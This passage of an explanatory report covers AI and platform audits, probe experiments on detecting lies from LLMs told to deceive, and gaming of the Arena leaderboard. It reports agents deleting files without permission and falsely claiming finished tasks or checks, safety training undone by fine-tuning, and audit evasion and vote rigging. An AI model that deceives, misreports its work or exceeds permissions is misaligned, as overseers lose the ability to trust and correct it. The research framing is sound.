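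These results show that unlabelled promotion matched to minors' interests can reach them through a gap in the law. They don't show that TikTok selects videos for minors because the videos are promotional. Where the programs had trained a feed to show beauty videos, for example, any promotion in those videos was likely to be about beauty. The adults' feeds had a similar pattern, with effects of 60 to 87 points for promotions by creators and brands. Comparing promotions with ordinary videos from the same feeds would help to show whether TikTok favours promotions or only matches videos to users' interests.

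The evidence that TikTok obeys the ban is also thin. The minors' accounts saw only 28 bought ads, compared with 515 for the adults' accounts. This suggests that TikTok shows minors fewer ads, but 28 are too few to establish that none relied on profiling. Each combination of age and interest also had only one account. Because a feed responds to everything an account has watched, a few early recommendations could affect hundreds of later ones. Running several identical accounts would show how much of the difference was due to chance.

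### Real histories or controlled conditions

A test account has only the history that the auditor gives it. The TikTok accounts had one interest each and were a day old when data collection began, while a real teenager may have years of activity and a dozen interests. If an algorithm responds to that longer history, an auditor using new accounts could miss the behaviour that matters most. The platform's owner may also detect and block the accounts.

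Volunteers' accounts have real histories, but these differ in so many ways that auditors can rarely tell which difference affected the result. In the Instacart test, the organisers could fix the store and the time but not each shopper's past purchases. They also had to discard more than half of the submissions. A program running a test account won't select the wrong product by mistake, but it needs constant supervision. The TikTok researchers monitored their accounts throughout the test.

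Test accounts avoid the privacy risks of using volunteers, but they affect other users. The test accounts' likes and saves add to the counts that everyone sees on videos and may influence what the platform recommends. Solarova and colleagues kept the number of accounts small for this reason.

Some projects combine the two methods because neither alone provides both real histories and controlled conditions. In a YouTube study by Homa Hosseinmardi and other researchers, programs first played the videos a real person had watched. Some then continued with that person's choices, while others followed YouTube's recommendations according to a fixed rule. Since the programs shared the same history, later differences showed the effect of the recommendations. On average, the programs that followed recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than those that followed the person's choices.

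Auditors can also use the methods one after the other. They might use test accounts to find out which characteristic changes a price, then ask volunteers for records to learn how many people the change affects.

### The legal risks

Most large platforms' terms of service forbid false accounts and automated data collection. An auditor who breaks them risks losing access and being sued for breach of contract. In the United States, auditors were more afraid of prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to access a computer "without authorization" or to exceed authorised access. If breaking a website's terms counted as exceeding authorised access, a researcher could commit a crime by creating an account for a fictitious job applicant.

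Christian Sandvig, who helped describe the five audit designs, joined other researchers in challenging the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in court. Some of them wanted to create fictitious profiles on hiring sites to test for discrimination. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court in Washington, DC held that breaking a public website's terms does not by itself violate the act. Since the planned research was not a crime, the judge dismissed the case as moot. The decision helped auditors, but it doesn't bind courts elsewhere.

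The Supreme Court took up the same law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant in Georgia had searched a licence-plate database for money. The court ruled that he hadn't exceeded his access, because he was entitled to use the database, though not for that purpose. Under the ruling, people exceed their access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them. The court left open whether only technical barriers, such as passwords, can put something off limits, or whether contracts can too. An auditor therefore takes a greater legal risk by getting around a technical block than by violating the terms of service.

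Neither ruling prevents an owner from suing for breach of contract. hiQ Labs, a company that collected data from public LinkedIn profiles, won an appeals court ruling in 2022 that collecting the data probably didn't violate the computer-fraud law. Later that year, another judge found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, partly because its contractors had used false profiles. hiQ was a business rather than an auditor, but a research group that creates test accounts could face the same kind of claim.

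Solarova and colleagues acknowledge that their test accounts may have broken TikTok's terms, but argue that Article 40(12) of the DSA permits this for research on systemic risks. The article gives qualifying researchers a right to publicly accessible platform data but doesn't mention invented accounts, so the team's protection may be less certain than they suggest. The Instacart volunteers took a smaller risk, since they were real people looking at prices Instacart offered them.

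A company can also stop an audit without going to court. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of the researchers behind the Ad Observer extension and cut off their access to its library of political ads. Facebook argued that the extension collected information about people who hadn't agreed to take part, and that an FTC privacy order required Facebook to protect users.

The argument is serious because volunteers can't consent on behalf of their friends. Facebook had already seen the harm this can cause in the Cambridge Analytica scandal, when a researcher's quiz app gathered data on millions of users' friends, which then went to a political consultancy. Data from an extension that copied whole news feeds could be misused in the same way.

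But Ad Observer was designed to copy ads, and the researchers replied that the people Facebook was worried about were advertisers, whose names were already public. Mozilla reviewed the code and found that it didn't collect personal posts or information about friends. An FTC official also wrote to Facebook that the agency's order allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. A system's owner who is worried about what an extension collects can ask for an independent review of the code before blocking the auditors.

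## What access owners grant and what it lets auditors find

Facebook could end the Ad Observer study because the researchers depended on accounts it controlled. An owner can also give auditors more access than the public gets. Each form of access lets auditors investigate new questions and exposes the owner to new risks. The table uses the letting agency's chatbot as an example.

| Form of access | A question it could answer about the chatbot | What the owner risks |
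|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Does it offer fewer viewings to people with certain names? | Bad publicity, and imitations trained on its answers |
| Research interface with higher limits | Is a gap of two or three percentage points real? | Computing costs, and misuse of versions without safeguards |
| Output probabilities | Does a name make an offer less likely even when the reply stays the same? | Clues to the model's size and design |
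| Internal values | Does the model infer a sender's race from the name? | More detailed clues, sometimes enough to reconstruct weights |
| Weights | Would a little retraining bring back behaviour the company trained out? | Theft of the whole model |
| Documents and logs | How did it treat real customers, and did staff know? | Loss of trade secrets and customers' privacy |
| A desk inside the company | Who decided to launch it, and on what evidence? | Leaks of any of the above, and staff time |

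### From the public interface to the company's offices

Cen and Alur consider black-box access the minimum an informative audit needs. The system's answers to auditors' queries show how it behaves in practice, and the same test works however the owner built it. But even a public interface can reveal a lot. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, cite research in which people used one to extract a model's training data or to train another model on its answers.

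Public services limit how many questions a user can send, which may leave an auditor with too few answers to detect a small difference. Their safeguards can also hide what the underlying model can do. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes giving evaluators versions of a model that don't refuse requests or that run without the usual filters. With these, an auditor can tell whether a good result comes from the model or from a filter. But a dishonest evaluator could plan a cyberattack with a model that never refuses.

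Owners can also withdraw research interfaces. Boutopoulou (2026) recounts in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that X, formerly Twitter, ended free access to its interface for academics in 2023, and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking posts on its platforms, a year later. Auditors can also have little time. According to Charnock and colleagues, the evaluator Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

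Output probabilities can save an auditor many queries. Suppose the letting chatbot must answer yes or no to a request for a viewing, and it says no to both Emily and Lakisha. The probabilities might show that "yes" had a 40% chance for Emily and a 10% chance for Lakisha. An auditor who saw only the replies would have to repeat the request many times to notice the difference. But researchers have used such probabilities to work out a model's internal dimensions, which companies treat as secret.

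A model's internal values can provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, or pandering to the user's views. An auditor who reads hundreds of conversations with conservative and liberal users and finds no sycophancy still can't rule it out in the next conversation. If a classifier couldn't tell from the model's internal values which users were conservative, that would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't treat the two groups differently.

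An auditor who has the weights can calculate which changes to an input would push the model towards a failure, instead of guessing. Some of the resulting attacks look like gibberish, so a human tester would almost never try them. The auditor can also retrain the model. Several studies have found that a small number of harmful examples can almost entirely undo a language model's safety training, which suggests that the training hid the dangerous abilities without removing them. Casper and colleagues propose letting auditors run such tests on the owner's servers without being able to copy the weights, to reduce the risk of theft.

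Documents and logs help auditors trace a fault to its cause. For example, researchers who examined widely used training datasets found child sexual abuse images that earlier checks had missed. But an owner's account of its system can be wrong. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of TikTok's explanations for its recommendations. For 34% of the videos shown to accounts that had never commented on anything, TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos". An auditor who read only TikTok's description of this feature would have missed the error.

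Auditors can also work inside the company, as METR's investigators did at OpenAI in 2026. There they can question engineers and follow up on surprising answers. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work for several developers might carry know-how from one to another. Casper and colleagues answer that employees may be the greater risk, because AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers.

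### Three experiments on access, data and computing power

Since companies resist giving deep access, it matters how much auditors gain from it. Goyal and colleagues measured this with probes, small neural networks trained to do an auditor's job. Each probe learned from examples for which the researchers knew the right answer, and they then tested it on new ones. They varied three resources together:

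- Access ranged from the model's final answer to the values in its internal layers. A neural network processes an input in successive layers, and each passes its results to the next.
- Data meant the number of queries or conversations the probe could use.
- Compute meant the size of the probe.

They ran every combination 64 times with different random starting points.

For the fairness gap, the researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on invented data, rewarding some for a wide gap and penalising others for it to produce a broad range. The probe then estimated each classifier's gap from between 4 and 100 queries. As long as the probe was reasonably large, more queries cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. A larger probe cut it by 2 to 10 points, and seeing further into the classifier by only 1 to 3. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between average outputs,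 so an auditor who can see the outputs mainly needs more of them.

An owner could defeat such a count by doctoring the answers. To simulate this, the researchers trained 1,500 more classifiers and tested whether the probe could distinguish honest responses to the auditor's input from doctored ones. They doctored a response by replacing it with the classifier's genuine response to a similar input that produced the opposite answer.

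Goyal and colleagues scored the detector by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen doctored response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

When the probe was given only the yes-or-no answers, it scored about 0.50 regardless of its size or the number of queries, because a "no" to one loan applicant looks the same as a "no" to another. On average, adding the number behind each answer raised the score by 0.08, and adding the last internal layer raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. The resulting average of about 0.69 is better than guessing but too low to justify accusing anyone of cheating. That average includes the smallest probes and samples, so an auditor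 with larger ones would do better.

The simulated cheat was also fairly simple. An owner could instead keep a separate, better-behaved model for auditors. That model's internal values would match the auditor's query, so a probe for mismatches would probably miss the deception.

The third experiment used four real language models (Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen) with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Each model received instructions, hidden from the probe, either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A user then asked it whether a statement was true. A wrong answer from a model told to deceive counted as a lie if the model otherwise got that statement right.

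The probes averaged 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers, and 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and the internal layer nearest the output. Adding that layer therefore helped more than having thirty times as many transcripts. With both the layer and 3,000 transcripts, the probes reached 0.98. Each deeper layer added 0.01 or less on average. The probes scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral when given only the text of the replies, so a rule about access based on one model might not suit another.

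The probes did much worse on kinds of lie they hadn't been trained on. With full access and the most data, they averaged 0.99 on the familiar kind and 0.67 on the new ones. In one of the new tests, where models under pressure chose a different answer from the one they gave in neutral conditions, the probes scored 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, no better than guessing. More data usually slightly lowered their scores on new kinds of lie. The probes may have learned to recognise a model that is following an instruction to lie, which wouldn't help with a model that lies for some other reason.

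A high AUROC can also mislead when lies are rare. A detector that scores about 0.96 might catch 90% of lies and flag 10% of honest replies. If 10 replies in 1,000 are lies, it would catch 9 lies and flag 99 honest replies.

The experiments on fairness gaps and doctored answers differ greatly from a real audit. Each classifier took only five numbers as input, while a bank's lending model might use hundreds. The researchers trained the fairness probe on 1,155 classifiers whose gaps they already knew, and no auditor of a bank has that many similar models with known gaps. The charts also show the best of the 64 runs on the test data, so a single audit would usually do worse. A better method, however, might do more with the same access. The exact figures therefore matter less than the differences between tasks.

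### Whether black-box access is enough

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access, which lets auditors only submit inputs and see outputs, isn't enough for a rigorous audit. The results depend on which inputs the auditor thinks to try. Black-box testing also can't separate a model from its filters or show why the system failed. If the owner knows the test questions, it can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. Google, by contrast, told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs.

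The experiments by Goyal and colleagues support Casper's group on detecting doctored answers, where outputs alone were useless, and partly on detecting lies. Goyal and colleagues also cite an exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team with only black-box access failed. But for finding fairness gaps, internal access was nearly useless compared with extra queries. For detecting lies, access to one layer gave almost all the benefit, so an owner could give an auditor what it needs for that test without handing over the whole model.

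Much of this difference comes from the researchers' aims. Casper and colleagues want auditors to find and explain unknown failures, while the probes measured something the researchers had already defined. None of the three experiments tested retraining, training data or searches for unusual inputs, which are central to the case for deeper access. Casper and colleagues also warn that a system can pass a simple discrimination test while its internal reasoning remains biased, and an accurate estimate of the fairness gap wouldn't reveal that bias.

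But the results on unfamiliar lies cast doubt on whether internal values can show that a model lacks a fault. A detector may find no lies because it can't detect the kind the model tells.

Charnock, Casper and colleagues suggest matching access to the stakes, with black-box access for a minor update and white-box access for a large jump in ability. The experiments suggest that access should also depend on what the audit is trying to find out. For an auditor checking a hiring tool for discrimination, thousands of queries may be more useful than the weights, however high the stakes. Using the public interface also has an advantage that neither group measured. An owner that sets up special access knows who the auditor is, and can more easily treat the auditor differently from its customers.

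### Requesting platform data under Article 40

In every arrangement described so far, the owner decides whether to grant access. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives some researchers a legal right to data from platforms and search engines that more than 45 million people in the EU use each month. According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), ChatGPT came under these rules in August 2026. The European Commission classed it as a search engine because the act has no category for AI services.

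To get public data, such as a searchable library of posts, researchers apply directly to the platform. According to European Commission (2025) guidance, they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and need it to study systemic risks. These risks include harm to elections, children and fundamental rights.

Researchers need a regulator's approval to access data the public can't see. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* lists seven criteria. Applicants can work outside the EU, but they must belong to a research organisation, so a group of volunteers can't apply on its own. Applicants must also promise to publish their results free of charge and meet conditions like those for public data.

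The regulator in the country where the platform is based makes the decision. This is usually Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, which was responsible for 15 of the 25 services covered in September 2025, according to its *Researcher survey report* (2025). If the regulator approves an application, it orders the platform to provide the data. The platform can ask for changes if it doesn't have the data or if access would endanger its security or trade secrets, but it can't refuse just because it dislikes the research question.

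*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes one of the earliest data requests, which the authors' team made to study how paid political content spread on TikTok during Romania's 2024 presidential election. The team asked for data including users' reports of harmful content and TikTok's internal moderation guidelines. It applied on 28 October 2025, the day the application site opened, and learned on 19 February 2026 that its application had failed five of the seven criteria.

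The team had not shown that its data security was good enough, and had not justified the data and the period it had asked for. Its members worked full time at two Dutch universities, but it couldn't prove that they qualified as researchers because the documents weren't in a language the Irish regulator accepts. Two members had taken part in a pilot for this kind of request. Goanta and Iamnitchi concluded that they had needed to prepare a legal case, with help from their universities' lawyers and security staff, but had written the request like a grant application. Few small research groups have such help readily available.

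Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). By mid-September, more than ten months after the site opened, they had approved none. Bruns (2026) reports this in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, citing a talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute. Many applications had failed and others were still under review.

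Applicants also have to guess what data a platform holds. Platforms must publish data catalogues, but Weller called these underdeveloped and superficial, and European Commission rules don't require them to be complete. She suggested asking for information that ordinary research interfaces leave out, such as how a platform profiles its users or flags problematic posts.

The Commission enforces the rules and can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. It has also opened proceedings against other platforms and accepted binding commitments from AliExpress, a Chinese shopping site. For non-public data, however, the obstacle up to September was getting requests approved, so the Commission had not yet had to deal with a platform that defied an approved request.

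### Analysing data without seeing it

Some of the conflict over access comes from the assumption that auditors must see data to study it. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes software, built by the non-profit OpenMined, that lets auditors study data without seeing it. The auditor sends a question as code. Once the owner approves it, the code runs on the owner's data and the auditor receives only the answer.

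In 2023, the French video site Dailymotion let outside researchers test its recommendation algorithm without seeing the underlying records, so neither side needed a lengthy legal review. Dailymotion put data on its videos, including their titles, tags and how strongly the algorithm recommended them, on a secure server. The researchers received invented data to develop their code with, and Dailymotion reviewed the code before letting it run on the real data. The researchers wanted to know whether the algorithm gave an extra push to videos with high scores for suggestive content, and they found no disproportionate push.

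The method protected users' privacy, but the result still depended on Dailymotion, which supplied the data and could have rejected the researchers' question. If the company had left out some videos, the researchers might not have noticed.

Auditors sometimes have secrets too. A government testing whether a model knows how to make a biological weapon won't want to give its questions to the developer. A secure enclave can protect both sides. It is a sealed-off part of a computer that runs only code both have approved and produces a certificate to prove it. The UK's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, tried one with Anthropic in 2024. The institute supplied biology questions and Anthropic supplied a model. Neither could see the other's material, although Anthropic could read the code that fed in the questions. After setup, the test took less than two hours.

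This was only a trial run, because the questions were already public and the model was GPT-2, a small system OpenAI released in 2019. Beers and Toner say doing the same with the largest models would take significant engineering work, but that researchers have solved the fundamental problems. Charnock and colleagues add that current enclaves require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

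The certificate shows which code ran, but not whether the model in the enclave is the one customers use. Beers and Toner expect later versions to check for swapped models and deleted records. In OpenMined's trials the owner could veto any question, so Beers and Toner also want laws that would make owners accept important research they would rather decline. Article 40 already lets a regulator make that decision for the largest platforms, and software like this could address some of those platforms' objections about privacy and trade secrets.

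## Turning public votes into rankings

Arena, the best-known public ranking of AI models, scores them using votes from visitors to its site. Developers want their models on it, so it doesn't need a regulator's help to get access to them. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched it in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later renamed it LMArena. They turned it into a company in 2025 and shortened the name to Arena in January 2026. By June 2026 visitors had cast more than 82 million votes, according to Arena. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite their Arena ranks when they launch models.

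### One vote, from prompt to score

Suppose a visitor asks for a polite letter to a landlord about a broken boiler. Arena sends the request to two models and shows their answers side by side without the models' names. The visitor picks the left answer, the right answer or a tie, and Arena records the vote.

Arena does not count every vote in its rankings. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes filters that drop most copies of very common prompts, conversations in which the user asks a model to identify itself, and votes from people with statistically odd voting patterns. Strengthening the first of these filters in July 2025 removed about 10% of all votes.

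Arena can't simply count wins, because beating a strong model is harder than beating a weak one. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, in *Chatbot Arena*, describe the scores as coefficients of a Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things that people compare in pairs. If A and B are the two models' scores, then on Arena's scale:

chance that the first model wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B − A) ÷ 400))

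With a lead of 100 points, the exponent is −0.25, and 10 to that power is about 0.56, so the stronger model should win 1 ÷ 1.56, or 64%, of its contests with the weaker one. A lead of 200 points raises that to 76%, and a lead of 10 points gives only 51.4%. The top-ranked model can give answers that most people couldn't tell from those of the model in fifth place.

Arena's software calculates the scores that make all the recorded votes most probable. A single vote barely changes them. If the model that wrote the winning boiler letter already had 3,000 votes against opponents of about its own strength, the new vote would raise its score by about 0.12 points.

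Chance affects scores much more. For a model that wins about half its contests, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in its score) is roughly 347 ÷ √n points, where n is the number of votes. That is 11 points after 1,000 votes, the minimum for Arena to list a model, and 6.3 points after 3,000. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the score, so a newly listed model could easily be 20 points better or worse than its score.

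### What the formula assumes

The Bradley–Terry model gives each AI model one number, as if its advantage over a rival were the same for every user and request. Suppose programmers prefer model A 70% of the time, and novelists prefer model B 70% of the time. With equal numbers of each, the models tie. If programmers grow to 60% of the voters, model A wins 54% of the votes and leads by about 28 points, though neither model has changed. Arena publishes separate rankings for fields such as medicine, law and software, which helps, but the voters in each are still people who chose to visit the site.

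A single scale also cannot represent cycles, in which one model usually beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first. The calculation treats votes as independent, although fifty votes from one person give Arena less information than one vote each from fifty people.

Finally, the basic formula assumes that only the two models affect the choice. Arena found exceptions after March 2026, when it began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into contests between two models. Users in these contests favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had handled the earlier part of the chat. Arena added a term for each bias to its calculation so that neither counts towards a model's score.

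### What voters reward and what they miss

A vote records which of two answers a person liked better just after reading them. That is a sensible test for the boiler letter, because the visitor knows the landlord and can judge the tone better than a specialist could. It works less well when someone asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, because that person presumably doesn't know the answer.

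People also like answers that look thorough. In August 2024 Arena's researchers added differences in length, headings, lists and bold type to the regression that produces the scores. Length had by far the largest effect. Once they held style constant, two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, fell in the ranking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Arena later made this adjustment, called style control, the default for its main text ranking. It has also worked on "sentiment control", an attempt to separate the effects of a model's emotional tone and its helpfulness.

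Such corrections remove the average effect of style, which can be too much or too little. A longer answer is sometimes better because it covers something the shorter one left out. The effect of style also varies with the task. In August 2025 Arena found that style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat, and returned to unadjusted scores for the search ranking while it studied the difference.

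In July 2026 Arena began measuring accuracy directly. Its software extracted factual claims from about 130,000 text contests and 40,000 search contests, and AI agents checked more than two million of them on the web. In the text contests, 87% of claims were true. Answers in those contests averaged five claims, so if errors were independent, about half of all five-claim answers would contain at least one false claim.

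Accuracy had only a weak positive correlation with voters' preferences. When Arena gave accuracy more weight, OpenAI's models rose or held steady, while Anthropic's and Google's fell or held steady. Visitors can now switch to a ranking that gives accuracy a weight of 25%, but Arena kept the ranking by preference as the default.

Votes also can't reveal a fairness gap, because each voter sees only the answers to a single person's request.

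### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

The most serious challenge to Arena came from an audit of its ranking by Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025). *The Leaderboard Illusion* combined records of two million contests from January 2024 to April 2025, involving 243 models from 42 developers. Arena had released most of these records. The researchers also scraped 5,800 contests and used data that Arena had given to Cohere, a Canadian AI developer.

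Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the ranking. They disclose this and say they began asking questions in 2024 because one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in too few contests. The Cohere connection gave them a motive to find fault, but also access to records that most academics would not have had.

Their main finding was that Arena let developers privately test unreleased models under false names, see how they scored and then decide which to release. Meta tested 27 private variants in one month before it launched Llama 4 in April 2025. The public saw the score of the model Meta chose but could not know how many others it had tried.

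Singh and colleagues also found that Arena didn't show all models equally often. Some models from OpenAI and Google appeared in up to 34% of a day's contests, ten times the highest rate for models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit developer. Over the whole period, Google's models received an estimated 19.2% of the data and OpenAI's received 20.4%, while the 83 open-weight models shared 29.7%. Arena had also stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired.

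A developer whose models appear more often in the Arena gets a more precise score and more of the prompts that voters write, which it can use for training. To estimate how much this data helps, the researchers trained versions of a model on different mixtures. When they raised the share of Arena data from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test made from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, a relative gain of 112%.

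### Arena's reply

Arena accepted some of the recommendations and disputed most of the claims.

It objected to a statement that open models made up only 8.8% of the ranking, and said the true figure was 40.9%. The figures differ mostly because the smaller one covers only fully open-source models, whose developers release more than the weights. Adding the paper's estimates for open-weight models brings the total to 38.6%.

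Arena denied favouring large companies in private testing. It argued that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for, and that large developers submitted more because they built more. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. But this count partly reflects an experiment by Singh and colleagues, who had entered some of Cohere's private variants to measure the benefit of private testing.

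Arena also denied that its policy was secret, pointing out that it had published rules for unreleased models in March 2024. An early version of LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* does mention "preview testing" with developers. But Arena also promised in its reply that a future policy would "explicitly state" that developers may test several variants, which suggests that the old one had not made this clear.

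Singh and colleagues entered identical copies of a model and received different scores. Arena correctly pointed out that the scores in their example, 1069 and 1054, had margins of error of about 27 and 20 points, so the difference was ordinary noise. But a developer can exploit that noise by keeping the higher score and withdrawing the lower.

On training, Arena replied that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so a gain there is weak evidence about human votes. That objection was fair in 2025, but in October 2026 Arena announced that it had trained image generators on five million of its own votes, combined with rewards for meeting written criteria, and that one had reached second place on its live ranking. Although the votes were only part of the training and the models produced images rather than text, the result supports the general claim that a developer with Arena's data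 can use it to rise in Arena's rankings.

Arena defended showing the best models more often on the grounds that visitors prefer good answers. It disagreed most sharply about how much private testing could raise a score. It said the claimed boost of more than 100 points came from a simulation with an arbitrary amount of variation, and estimated the real effect at about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes.

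### How much luck adds to the best score

Arena's estimate is easy to check. Suppose a developer enters several equally good variants and publishes only the highest score. Each score is partly luck, and luck probably raised the highest one most. On average, the highest of ten scores exceeds the true value by about 1.5 standard errors, and the highest of 50 by about 2.25.

| Equally good variants | Excess with 1,000 votes each | Excess with 3,000 votes each |
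|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

The last figure is close to Arena's 11, and ties could explain the difference. A tie counts as half a win for each model, which makes the results less variable. If a third of votes were ties, 14 points would become about 12.

An undeserved 14 points would raise a model's expected win rate against an equally strong one from 50% to only 52%, but could move the model up several places near the top of a crowded ranking.

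Fresh votes remove the excess because the luck doesn't carry over to them, but the speed depends on whether Arena keeps the old votes. If Arena discarded them at launch, the expected excess would immediately fall to zero. If it kept 3,000 early votes and added 2,000 new ones, the 14 points would shrink to about nine. With 27,000 new votes, they would shrink to between one and two. Arena is right that the effect fades, but it is largest on launch day, when journalists and customers are watching most closely.

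A developer's variants are rarely equally good, so choosing the best of them can bring a real improvement. Suppose the true strengths of 50 variants vary with a standard deviation of 20 points. With 3,000 votes each, the winner's score would be about 47 points above the average variant's. Roughly 43 of those points would reflect greater strength, and the rest would be luck. Private testing can therefore produce large gains, mostly by finding a stronger variant. Arena has the stronger argument about the size of the luck, but Singh and colleagues have the stronger argument about disclosure, since nobody outside can correct for the luck without knowing how many variants a developer tried.

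"Stronger" here means better at winning Arena votes. With Llama 4, the model that won those votes was different from the one Meta released for download. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Meta's model entered the ranking in second place after 27 private tests. It was an experimental version that Meta had tuned to please people. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena complained that Meta "should have made it clearer". When Arena tested the downloadable model, it came 32nd. More votes would not have exposed this problem, because voters preferred the experimental version.

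### False votes and missing votes

Any voter can try to manipulate the ranking with false votes. If a model has 3,000 honest votes and wins half its contests, about 90 false votes in its favour would raise its rating by 10 points. With 30,000 honest votes, the same increase would take about 900 false votes.

An attacker who wants to rig Arena's votes must first work out which model wrote an answer, because Arena hides the names. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker could identify a model from its answers more than 95% of the time. In an offline simulation of Arena, roughly a thousand votes were enough to change the ranking. Arena's founders took part in the research and used it to strengthen their defences.

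*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a faster way to raise a model's ranking than waiting for that model to appear among nearly 200. Because the calculation links all the scores, an attacker can also help a model by voting in contests between others, for instance against a rival just above it. Using about 1.7 million past votes, the researchers showed that a few hundred false votes could move a model up.

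LMArena (2025) lists protections that make crude attacks harder, including software that blocks bots, a daily limit on votes from each internet address and a delay before new results appear. Its filter for odd voting patterns should catch someone who always votes for one company, but it would have more trouble with a group of people who vote honestly most of the time and cheat only in a few close contests. LMArena now disqualifies a vote if the voter asks a model its name, but voters can still recognise a model by its style without leaving such a trace.

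Even when voters are honest, a ranking can depend on a handful of votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched one set of 57,477 Arena votes for the most influential ones. Removing just two of them put a different model in first place. The top two models were practically tied, so the order between them carried no information. The result doesn't show that the ranking is mostly noise, because losing two votes at random would almost never change the leader. On a smaller test with expert judges and carefully written questions, the researchers had to remove about 3% of the votes to change the leader.

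### What Arena has changed

By late October 2026, Arena had adopted some of the five recommendations from Singh and colleagues. The right-hand column comes from Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| Recommendation | Arena's policy |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Arena reports private results only to the developer, who can also withdraw a variant during the test |
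| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Developers may test several, "subject to our system's constraints" |
| Retire equal shares of open and closed models | Arena may retire models that are unavailable, outdated or worse than cheaper ones |
| Choose contests that reduce uncertainty fastest | Public models usually have equal chances of appearing, with some adjustments |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

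The withdrawal rule still treats released and unreleased models differently. Once Arena starts testing a public model, nobody can stop the test and Arena will publish the score, but a developer can abandon a private variant that is doing badly.

Since September 2025, if a model first competed under a false name, Arena has labelled its score "preliminary" until enough fresh votes come in. Arena's original plan applied only to developers that had tested more than ten variants at once, and required 2,000 fresh votes. The current rule covers any model that Arena tested anonymously, but doesn't specify how many votes are enough. In response to the Llama 4 problem, Arena also requires a developer that wants a ranking for a model just before its release to confirm in writing that the public will get the same model.

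Arena now gives a contest less weight the more often the models in it appear, which makes the scores fairer by reducing the effect of unequal exposure. However, a developer whose models appear more often still collects more conversations, and Arena continues to share conversations from private tests with developers to help them improve their models.

### From votes to agents' behaviour

Votes are a poor way to judge AI agents, because an agent may work for an hour and then falsely report that it has finished, and a user who believes the report will be satisfied. In October 2026 Arena therefore introduced an Alignment Index, which compares 27 models across 90,000 sessions in which people used agents for their own work. It counts unauthorised actions, claims credited to the wrong source, and "deceptive completion", in which an agent falsely reports that it has done a task. Arena found that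 newer generations of models did better, but even leading models deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they hadn't.

Each model has about 3,300 sessions on average, enough to distinguish a 1% failure rate from a 2% one. The sessions also come from real work, unlike the invented scenarios in Gray Swan's tracker. But users bring different tasks, so a model used for harder ones could look worse than it is unless Arena corrects for this.

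Counting behaviour also requires definitions, and Arena has already had to fix some in its separate ranking of agents. Its "steerability" score originally recorded only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it, so a model that made no mistakes earned nothing and one that made many had more chances to score. Arena changed this in September 2026. In October it replaced simple rules for spotting failed computer commands with an AI judge, and many models' positions shifted. Arena's research found that AI judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than humans do, so it matters which company's model does the judging.

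### Who pays for the ranking

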